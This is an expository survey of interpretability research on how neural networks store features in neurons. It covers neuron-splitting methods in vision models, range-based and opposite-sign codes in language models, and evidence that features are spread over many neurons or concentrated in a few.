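Hesse and colleagues split a channel by inserting an extra layer in which three channels replace the original. For channel 1660, the clock channel keeps every incoming connection except those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower channel keeps all except those that matter mainly for clocks. Connections that matter for both or neither are therefore in both channels. A third, residual channel contains only these shared connections, and the network subtracts its output from the sum of the other two.

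A connection counts as mainly for cauliflowers if its average contribution on cauliflower images, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, is still larger than its contribution on clock images. An automatic search picks the factor that best separates the two new channels on the training images.

For example, suppose the original channel has weights of 2, 2 and 1 from upstream channels for clock digits, cauliflower florets and bright surfaces. A clock photograph with upstream values of (1, 0, 0.5) and a cauliflower photograph with (0, 1, 0.5) both give 2.5:

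| Photograph | Original channel | Clock channel | Cauliflower channel | Residual channel | Clock + cauliflower − residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cauliflower | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The original value is the same for both photographs, but the new channels separate them because each uses different upstream connections. The rest of the network receives the same number as before, so its output doesn't change.

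Hesse and colleagues tested the split of channel 1660 on ImageNet's validation images, which they had not used to make the split. They drew density plots showing how often the original channel and the two new ones took each value. On clock images, the clock channel's curve closely followed the original channel's, while the cauliflower channel was mostly inactive, and the reverse was true on cauliflower images.

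They then repeated the test for every channel in the layer that met their definition. The table gives each new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Images | Channel for concept 1 | Channel for concept 2 | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Concept 2 | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The negative values mean that the connections for one concept slightly lower the original channel's output on images of the other. Without those connections, the matching channel rises above 100%. The parts should add up to exactly 100% in each row, but the published averages add up to 105% and 104%, and Hesse and colleagues do not explain the difference. The averages also leave out some images, possibly up to a quarter, because the original channel supplied 3% or less of the layer's total on them.

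This work uses class labels as a proxy for features. The upstream patterns for photographs labelled "digital clock" and "cauliflower" differ, but the labels don't identify what in the photographs causes the difference. The search would miss a feature that appears in only a few images of each class. It could also mistake one feature for two if the feature reaches the neuron through different pathways, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads do. This mistake is less likely for classes as unrelated as clocks and cauliflowers, though they could still share a texture or shape.

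### Dogs, violins and oceans in DINOv2

Some methods split neurons without labels. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups the images that activate a neuron most strongly by which upstream circuits were active. This worked better than grouping by neuron activations when evaluated with CLIP, a model that represents images by their content. But *PURE* does not change the network, so it creates no new units to inspect or modify.

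Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, combined unlabelled grouping with an exact split like the one for channel 1660. They mainly studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one. In its last layer, 3,072 neurons feed 768 outputs, and DUNE splits these outputs. Bağcı and colleagues call the outputs neurons, though they are not neurons in the strict sense because they go into the residual stream without passing through a nonlinearity.

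One output responds to dogs, violins and oceans. DUNE splits it in five steps:

1. **Collect examples.** DUNE runs the model on ImageNet's training images, samples two patches from each, and keeps the 400,000 patches on which the output is highest. As ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, this is roughly the top 16% of the sampled patches.
2. **Compute contribution vectors.** The output is a weighted sum of the 3,072 upstream neurons plus a constant. For each patch, DUNE lists the terms of this sum instead of adding them up. Entry j is W_j × q_j, where q_j is the value of upstream neuron j and W_j is its weight. DUNE then scales the list to length 1, so that only the pattern matters and not its strength.
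3. **Cluster the vectors.** An algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups among the vectors and leaves ambiguous ones out. It works out the number of groups from the data, and DUNE's standard setting requires at least 1,000 patches in each. Dogs, violins and oceans should each form a group, because different upstream neurons detect them.
4. **Split the weights.** DUNE creates one subunit per group and divides each upstream weight among the subunits, according to how strongly the upstream neuron contributes to each group.
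5. **Add the subunits.** Their sum replaces the original output.

The fourth step uses a margin between 0 and 1, which DUNE sets separately for each output. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and an upstream neuron has a weight of 6. If its average contributions to dogs, violins and oceans are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05, the last two are each less than half the first, so the dog subunit gets the whole weight. If they are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, the violin contribution is more than half the dog contribution, but the ocean contribution is less than half of either, so the dog and violin subunits get 3 each. If they are 0.3, 0.28 and 0.25, all three are more than half the largest, so each subunit gets 2.

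The parts always add up to 6. DUNE divides the constant in the same way, so the subunits' sum equals the original output for any input, including images not used in the clustering.

Bağcı and colleagues used several scores to measure whether the subunits were easier to interpret. The coherence score is the average similarity, in DINOv2's representations, among the 100 images that activate a unit most. The prediction score is 100 times the correlation between a unit's activation on new images and a prediction based on a single concept.

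| Units | Coherence score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Weights divided at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The random split shows that having more units does not alone explain the improvement. The sparse autoencoder with the best prediction score reached 33.0, but replacing the outputs with its reconstruction lowered DINOv2's classification accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%, while DUNE leaves accuracy unchanged. Even so, a correlation of 0.34 is modest, so any single concept leaves much of a typical subunit's activity unexplained.

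The benefit also depends on the model. In a vision transformer trained with labels, the prediction score rose from 11.3 to 42.9. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, it rose only from 18.2 to 18.5, although coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7.

In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 outputs into groups. The number of groups depends on settings such as the minimum group size, so this doesn't mean that 673 outputs each hold several unrelated features. Mixed features are also unsurprising in outputs that don't follow a nonlinearity, because their coordinates have no special meaning.

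Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, with less consistent results. In a test on one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a language-model judge was shown five passages, four of which activated the same unit, and had to pick out the other one. It scored 20.3% on the original units and 20.8% on DUNE's subunits, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The subunits were much easier to recognise from their strongest activations, and the score rose to 38.3% when the test counted only activations above 75% of a subunit's maximum.

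### Do these neurons match the predictions?

In all of these examples, both features raise the neuron's value. This rules out the opposite-sign code for these pairs, but it is weak evidence about how common that code is, because the methods were unlikely to find it. Feature visualisation, as applied to 4e:55, searches for images that raise a neuron's value. The search in ResNet-50 requires a channel to contribute to both class scores, and a ReLU neuron that car fronts push down to zero contributes nothing. DUNE uses only the highest values of each output. DINOv2's outputs can be negative, but DUNE could not distinguish an output that was positive for dogs and negative for cars from an ordinary dog unit.

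Channel 1660's ranges for clocks and cauliflowers appear to overlap, at least at the top. Both produce its strongest responses, so a high value isn't enough to tell which one is in the photograph. This is evidence against the offset code, in which each feature has its own band of values. The overlap at lower values is less clear. Hesse and colleagues drew their density plots to compare the original channel with the new ones, so they don't quantify the overlap between the two classes.

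A neuron's strongest examples can be misleading. If its activity fell in a high band for dogs and a lower band for cars, its top images would all show dogs. To avoid this kind of error, Gorton divided each feature's activity into ten equal intervals, from zero to the maximum, and sampled images from every interval. A similar check on channel 1660 or the DINOv2 output, with the images sorted by concept, would test the offset code directly.

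In both a merged code and a spread code, features can push a neuron the same way over the same range. Other neurons in the layer distinguish the features in a spread code but not in a merged code. The splits of ResNet-50 and DINOv2 can't show which code a layer uses, because they rely on differences in the previous layer. Clocks and cauliflowers would produce different patterns there even if the next layer merged them completely.

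After its last convolution, ResNet-50 adds an earlier signal to each channel, applies a ReLU and averages each channel over the image. It then computes every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Channel 1660 supports both the clock and cauliflower classes, and its high values don't distinguish them. When the network correctly labels a clock and a cauliflower that both activate the channel strongly, the difference in scores must therefore come mostly from other channels, as the spread code predicts. Gorton's double-curve neuron is also consistent with a spread code, since the autoencoder could separate the two curves by using other neurons in the same layer.

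The more processing a network does after the layer under study, the harder it is to tell what later layers use. Bağcı and colleagues tested how DUNE's subunits affect the photograph captions written by LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. They asked the model whether a photograph contained, for example, a cake, and identified the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". When they set the subunits responsible for 80% of the positive contribution to zero and had the model describe the photograph, the object disappeared from 54% of captions, and 67% of the other objects remained. The same procedure with the original units removed the object from only 15% of captions and kept 79% of the other objects.

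The subunits therefore affect the model's output in fairly specific ways. But later layers receive only their sum, so setting the cake subunit to zero changes only that number. If photographs of a cake and a violin can produce the same sum, a later layer needs information from other units to distinguish them.

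## Language models: do concepts occupy separate ranges of one neuron's value?

If photographs of cakes and violins produced different ranges of values in one unit, a later layer could tell them apart from that unit alone. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that language models separate concepts this way. Of the claims about trained models, theirs is the closest to an offset code.

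### News topics, emotions and film reviews

Haider and colleagues studied BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using the labels of five text datasets as concepts. IMDB and SST2 label reviews as positive or negative, and the other three label texts by emotion (Emotions), news topic (AG-News) or subject (DBPedia-14, which has 14 subjects). BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 had extra training on these tasks, while Llama predicted each label from a few examples in its prompt, without extra training.

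Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream, which is not a neuron in the strict sense. Most of their results come from the second-to-last layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, they recorded values at the position where the model is about to predict the label, so the values may reflect the coming answer, such as "Sports", as much as the article's content.

For each label, Haider and colleagues ranked the coordinates by their average absolute value and called the top ones salient. In GPT-2, the top 30% for positive IMDB reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets of this size. They count a coordinate as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one label. This is a weak test, because a coordinate with a value of about 10 on every review would be salient for both labels without responding to either.

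They then looked at each coordinate's values separately for each label. The values usually formed a roughly normal distribution (a bell curve), and the curves for different labels often had different centres. A coordinate passed their normality test if its cumulative distribution stayed within 10 percentage points of a normal one. In Llama, between 91% and almost 100% of coordinates passed, depending on the dataset.

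An appendix reports how much the curves for two labels overlap, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random text with the first label has a higher value than a random text with the second. It is 0.5 if neither label tends to have higher values, and 1 if the first label's values are always higher. The table gives the share of comparisons with little overlap and the share with a lot.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
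|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 4% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 28% |

In their abstract, Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal, which is fair for BERT on DBPedia-14 but not for Llama on Emotions. The labels also overlap least in the models with extra training on the classification task. That training rewards separating the labels, so these results may be weak evidence of how language models ordinarily store concepts.

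The overlap also depends on the coordinate and the layer. In plots for Llama on AG-News, the highest-ranked coordinates separated the topics best and the lowest-ranked ones worst. Two GPT-2 coordinates were salient for all four news topics, but coordinate 480 partly separated the topics, while the curves for coordinate 675 overlapped completely. The topics overlapped heavily in GPT-2's early layers, began to separate around layers 5 and 6 of 12, and separated further in later layers.

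### How a linear code produces the same pattern

In a linear code, a feature adds a fixed vector to the activations, so it shifts almost every coordinate. Suppose the "Sports" feature adds 0.5 to one coordinate, and all the other features together give that coordinate a standard deviation of 0.25. The values for sports articles then form a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the centre for other articles.

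For two normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between their centres in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A gap of two standard deviations gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. The coordinate then separates the topics well, even though no range of its values is exclusive to one topic.

A low overlap is therefore weak evidence for dedicated ranges. If overlap means the area that two bell curves share, it falls below 25% once their means are more than 2.3 standard deviations apart. If it means 2 × (1 − AUROC), a distance of 1.6 standard deviations is enough.

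The bell curves are also inconclusive. Sums of many small, independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution, so a coordinate that many features share should have one. But an offset code, in which each concept occupies its own range of values, could also have bell-shaped bands.

Haider and colleagues also read texts from different parts of a label's range. For coordinate 1525 in Llama, the texts at the centre of the "Sci/Tech" range were about subjects such as computer chips. Texts near the top leaned towards business, including one about subscription plans for Wi-Fi hotspots, and near the bottom was an article about genetically altered mice that could run for hours. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts occupy characteristic regions. However, a linear code would produce a gradual change from one topic to the next, whereas an offset code would leave gaps between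 the topics.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng also found that a neuron's lower values often come from very different inputs than its highest values. The highest range accounted for a very small part of the neuron's causal effect. They propose describing each neuron as a linear combination of concepts, which doesn't require a separate range for each concept.

### Erasing one range

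To test whether the ranges matter to the model, Haider and colleagues assigned each label a range on each coordinate:

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate's values on texts with that label, and τ sets the width of the range. The paper uses τ = 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution.

They then tried to make the model lose one label while keeping the others. In one version, they set the label's salient coordinates to zero on every text. In the other, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell within the label's range. They did this to 50% of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

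| Model and dataset | Target label, always zero | Target label, zero in range | Other labels, always zero | Other labels, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

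Both versions removed the target label about equally well, but the range version did less damage to the other labels. Haider and colleagues say it reduced that damage by up to 25 points, and by 14 on Llama. Their results table suggests that they switched the models, since the 25-point reduction is for Llama on DBPedia-14 and the largest for GPT-2 is 14 points. The range version also did less harm to Llama's general text prediction. Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with 12 to 13 when the coordinates were always set to zero.

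Llama still lost between 48 and 66 points of accuracy on the labels that the range version was supposed to spare. The ranges are too wide to isolate one label, as a calculation for two bell curves with the same spread shows:

| Gap between centres, in standard deviations | AUROC | Other label's values inside the target's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 69% |
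| 3 | 0.98 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.6% |

Even at an AUROC of 0.92, the range version would set 69% of the other label's values to zero. It leaves the remaining 31% unchanged, so it should do less damage than setting every value to zero, even in a purely linear code. A fairer comparison would change the same number of values on the other labels' texts but choose them without using the ranges.

Haider and colleagues found a similar advantage when they applied the method to sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and concluded that these directions still mix concepts. As with the coordinates, the advantage could also come from changing fewer values.

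### What would reveal an offset code

An offset code should make the coordinate's value jump when a feature first appears, while a linear code should change it gradually. A researcher could test this by writing a series of articles, each with slightly more about sport than the last, and recording the value for each.

A later layer must also respond more to values inside a range than to values on either side. A researcher could test this by gradually raising the coordinate from below the "Sports" range to above it. If later layers respond this way, the model's probability for "Sports" should rise and then fall. If they respond linearly, raising the coordinate should keep shifting the evidence for "Sports" in the same direction. Setting values to zero can't distinguish the two cases, because it removes the coordinate's effect in both.

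Repeating the measurements along random directions in the same space would also help. A linear code shifts the mean along almost every direction, not only the coordinate axes. If random directions separated the labels as well as single coordinates do, the ranges would not be specific to those coordinates.

### Opposite pairs in language models

There is also little evidence that language models use the opposite-sign code for unrelated features, as the toy models do. A direction that is positive for "past" and negative for "future" is not an example, because past and future are opposite ends of one property.

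Sparse autoencoders find pairs of nearly opposite directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied directions that were active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens were paired with another direction that pointed almost exactly the opposite way. They then removed the space that the frequent directions covered and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few frequent directions, so the original ones reflect something in the model, not just an accident of training.

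However, the autoencoder may create the pairs by splitting one property in two. A standard autoencoder can only use each direction with positive values, so it needs two directions for a property that varies above and below its baseline. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived the best solution for data that vary along a single line. With a weak sparsity penalty, the best baseline is the median. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median, and one direction is enough. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of the median, and the best solution uses two opposite directions. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when an autoencoder can use negative values.

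An opposite-sign code for two sparse features would also produce a pair of opposite directions, but both would rarely be active. Sun and colleagues found that rarely active directions were less likely than frequently active ones to have an opposite partner. This is evidence against the opposite-sign code as a common way to store sparse features, but it isn't conclusive, because an autoencoder can miss one feature of an opposite pair, as it did in the toy model with cosines near −1.

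Many of the frequent directions that Sun and colleagues could interpret track a general property of the text or of the model's prediction. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and one pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. In another pair, one direction is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other is active on names and function words such as "the" and "in". More than half of the frequent directions remain unexplained.

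Some pairs in the middle layers are closer to the toy code. In one text, a direction was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the same two directions separated healthcare from a press conference. The sign seems to mark which of the two topics the text is discussing, even though the topics are not opposites.

Sun and colleagues tested whether such directions affect what the model writes. They had Gemma continue a text three times, once unchanged and once with its activations pushed towards each direction in the pair. Another language model classified each continuation by the topic it resembled. For one pair, 81.5% of the changes in topic went the intended way. For the best-performing pairs, 2% to 5% of continuations were classified as unclear when compared with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when compared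 with examples from other texts.

Two unrelated topics can therefore share one direction, and the sign affects the output. But the topics change from text to text, whereas in the toy code a positive value always means the same feature. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each pair of topics reflects one abstract property that is hard to describe.

Autoencoders that allow negative values let researchers examine both ends of a direction at once. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) trained this kind of autoencoder on four language models, keeping the values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. In their main example, one direction was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. "Man" and "woman" are opposite values of one property, so the example does not match the toy code.

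Zhu and colleagues also report that allowing negative values gives better reconstruction than allowing only positive ones. This is weak evidence about how the model itself encodes concepts because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, negative values effectively double the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. A more direct test would compare the inputs at the positive and negative ends of many such directions and count how often they are unrelated.

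### Negative values in real neurons

Many language models use smoother nonlinearities that, unlike the ReLU, can output negative values. One of them, GELU, turns an input of 3 into about 3 and an input of −3 into almost zero, and its output never falls below about −0.17. A GELU neuron could therefore carry only a weak version of the opposite-sign code.

Gated neurons are better suited than ungated ones to representing different concepts in separate ranges of their value. A gated neuron computes two values from the residual stream, a gate g and a second value x, and outputs Swish(g) × x. Swish, also called SiLU, has a shape similar to GELU. When g is large and positive, the output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on x. A positive output adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative output subtracts it.

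*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines six such neurons in the language model OLMo-7B in detail. Many of them had much larger values on one side of zero than on the other, and the larger side was often easier to interpret. One neuron promotes the word "when" if its value is negative and suppresses it if its value is positive, so both signs concern the same word.

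Neuron 31.9634, which affects the word "again", is the closest candidate for a neuron that stores unrelated features at opposite signs. Its strong positive values often occur on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where it suppresses "again". Its strong negative values occur in contexts with no obvious connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that unrelated features sometimes push the residual stream away from "again" by accident, because their directions overlap, and that the neuron corrects this. If so, the negative values reduce interference and do not store a second feature. The six neurons are also a poor guide to how often neurons use opposite signs for different features, because Gerstner and Schütze chose ones from the last layers that they expected to be interpretable.

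Other evidence suggests that negative values can carry finer distinctions. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons' values just before the nonlinearity. They selected the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer whose values were furthest from a normal distribution. In models with smooth nonlinearities, these neurons' values often formed several peaks in the negative range. The neurons took quite different negative values for similar inputs, especially function words such as determiners and prepositions.

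Kong and colleagues set only the negative values of these neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. All three models became much worse at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Kong and colleagues had to change about 20% to 50% of each layer to raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons whose values were closest to a normal distribution. This did much less harm to grammar, but in Llama it raised the average error on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension by about 11 points, compared with about 4 points for the selected 1%.

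The separate peaks are better evidence for bands than the shifted bell curves in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. SiLU, the nonlinearity in these three models, also responds weakly to the middle of the negative range. Its output is lowest, about −0.28, at an input of −1.28, and is closer to zero for negative inputs on either side. But this shape can also merge different values, because inputs of −0.5 and −2.5 both give about −0.19.

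These neurons separate similar words, whereas the offset code in the 2022 thread was meant to separate unrelated features. Setting every negative value to zero also removes all the peaks at once, so it can't show whether the model reads them as separate bands. Testing that would require moving a value from one peak to another and checking whether the model treats the word differently.

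## How one feature is spread over many neurons

The overlapping curves in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* show that many single coordinates in Llama carry very little information about which emotion a text expresses. But a later layer receives thousands of coordinates at once and can combine many weak signals into a clear one.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a neuron's values on dog photographs and on car photographs form two bell curves with the same spread, and the dog curve's centre is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then Φ(0.3/√2), or 0.58. Given the neuron's values for one photograph of each kind, someone who guessed that the higher value came from the dog would be right 58% of the time.

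If we add up the activations of n neurons that each have this shift and otherwise vary independently, the distance between the two centres grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation of the sum grows only in proportion to √n, because independent variations partly cancel. The centres are therefore 0.3√n standard deviations apart. With a hundred neurons, they are 3 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.

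Neurons in the same layer rarely vary independently. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the gap is 0.3n/√(n + n(n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 0.3/√ρ.

| Neurons added | AUROC, independent neurons | AUROC, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the sum of any number of neurons detects dog heads no better than the sum of ten independent ones. A different read-out can exceed this limit if dog heads raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others. If they raise it in 50 neurons and lower it in another 50, subtracting the second group's total from the first's keeps the whole signal and removes the variation that all hundred share. The AUROC is then 0.99, even with the correlation.

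The list of shifts is the feature's direction. The same hundred neurons could also carry a second feature, such as "taken at night", that raises all of them by 0.3. This wouldn't change the dog reading, which is the difference between the two groups, and a dog head wouldn't change the sum of all hundred, which measures the night feature. Every neuron would respond to both features, but no single neuron would detect either one well. The two directions are perpendicular, as in the rotated two-neuron layer, so this is not superposition.

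A researcher who removes one neuron at a time can easily miss a feature that is spread over many neurons. Removing one of the hundred independent neurons reduces the gap only from 3 to 2.98. If the same total signal were spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, each neuron would shift by only 0.03 standard deviations and have an AUROC of 0.51.

### Early evidence: softmax linear units and sparse probes

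The oldest evidence that language models spread one feature over many neurons is the SoLU experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax. The softmax gives every neuron in the layer a share between 0 and 1, and the largest inputs get by far the largest shares.

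Suppose one neuron in a layer of eight has an input of 4 and the others have an input of 0. Its output is about 3.5. If four neurons have an input of 1 instead, each outputs 0.18. The inputs add up to 4 in both cases, but the outputs add up to 3.5 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The activation function therefore penalises features that activate many neurons weakly.

LayerNorm, the normalisation step that restored performance, subtracts the layer's average from each output and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation. It turns the four weak outputs into 1 and the four zeros into −1. The single strong output becomes 2.65, and the other seven become −0.38. Both sets of outputs then have the same vector length, so a spread-out feature reaches the next layer at full strength again, at least when no concentrated feature is active at the same time.

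This shows that the model depended on something that SoLU suppressed and LayerNorm restored. Spread-out features are a good candidate, but SoLU also shrinks a layer's output in general, and LayerNorm makes many networks easier to train for reasons unrelated to features. Nobody identified a specific feature that was suppressed and then restored. More direct evidence would come from decoding a particular feature from the small outputs and showing that removing it worsens the predictions related to it.

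The final SoLU models had more neurons with a recognisable meaning, with little or no loss in performance. *Softmax Linear Units* warns that SoLU may achieve this partly by "hiding" other features. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly believe they had understood every feature.

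*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used *sparse probes* to examine particular features in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature well, one neuron is enough, but if accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread over more neurons.

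In the early layers, the probes identified word combinations such as "social security" from several neurons, each of which also responded to other combinations. For example, if one neuron responds to "social security" and "blood pressure", and another to "social security" and "prime factors", only "social security" activates both. The five-neuron toy network worked the same way, with a different pair of neurons for each of its ten features. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed dedicated to one broader property, such as the text being in French.

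Features within one model can be spread over different numbers of neurons. The probes measure how many neurons a classifier needs to detect a feature, but the model itself may use more or fewer. The probes also find only features that researchers already have labels for.

### Dictionaries for a one-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse autoencoders removed the need for labels. In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied them to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and obtained thousands of directions. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. But a model with so few neurons is under unusual pressure to use each one for several features, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

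In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. In each, fewer than 300 directions were active on a typical token, and together these explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

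Templeton and colleagues tested whether directions in the residual stream just reproduce single neurons from earlier layers. They correlated a random sample of directions from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the directions, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The best-matching neurons also had almost nothing in common with the directions in meaning.

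If a direction's activity were the sum of n independent neurons that vary equally, its correlation with each would be 1/√n. A correlation of 0.3 would then mean about 11 neurons, so most of the directions would draw on at least that many. The true number could be quite different, because neurons are correlated with each other and because attention layers, which move information between words, also write to the residual stream.

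Sampled neurons were also harder to interpret than sampled directions. Most of the 50 neurons the researchers inspected by hand were active in several unrelated contexts. In a separate comparison of 100 neurons and 100 directions, another Claude model wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were clearly better for the directions.

### Small groups of neurons that control a behaviour

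Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the methods used to measure neurons explained much of why many researchers had concluded by 2024 that neurons were too mixed to study directly.

Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the highest-ranked neurons active and fixed all the others at their average over the dataset. Keeping about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons active preserved almost the whole preference. Fixing only those 200 at their averages almost eliminated it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder directions needed about as many units.

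Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of a block's output, which are not strictly neurons, and circuits made of them were about a hundred times larger. A better method for estimating contributions closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

The 200 neurons may have other functions in other texts, as they would in a spread code, so the result doesn't mean that each is dedicated to agreement. Fixing the rest at their averages also preserves whatever all the test sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next, and this information may come from neurons outside the 200.

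In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Changing the "state" group, however, didn't alter the top answer. The 23 neurons are a favourable sample, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

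Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups without choosing the tasks first. They ran the same Llama model on ten million prompts, listed the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prompt, and grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed only if removing it changed the prediction and removing all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely intact. The second removal spared a few neurons that rank among their layer's five most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

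After the word "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Without them, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities don't change. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When they kept only the six neurons and the four frequently influential ones, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median was 0.053.

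They also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, on 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the effect on its own, but the other five can replace it. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore have shown no effect, as in the hundred-neuron example, although here six neurons with unequal signals are enough to hide it. Some groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

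Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The other 90% may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on small groups that the search missed because it looked only at the last word of each prompt and could not assign a neuron to two groups in the same run.

### Sparse in what sense?

The hundred-neuron example relies on small shifts that are useful only in large numbers. One way to test how much a model depends on such shifts is to delete all the weak activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few selected blocks of neurons, called experts. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neurons to zero, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

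This is good evidence against the most extreme form of spreading, in which every feature is a tiny shift on every neuron, but many neurons still remain. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% leaves out an additional expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

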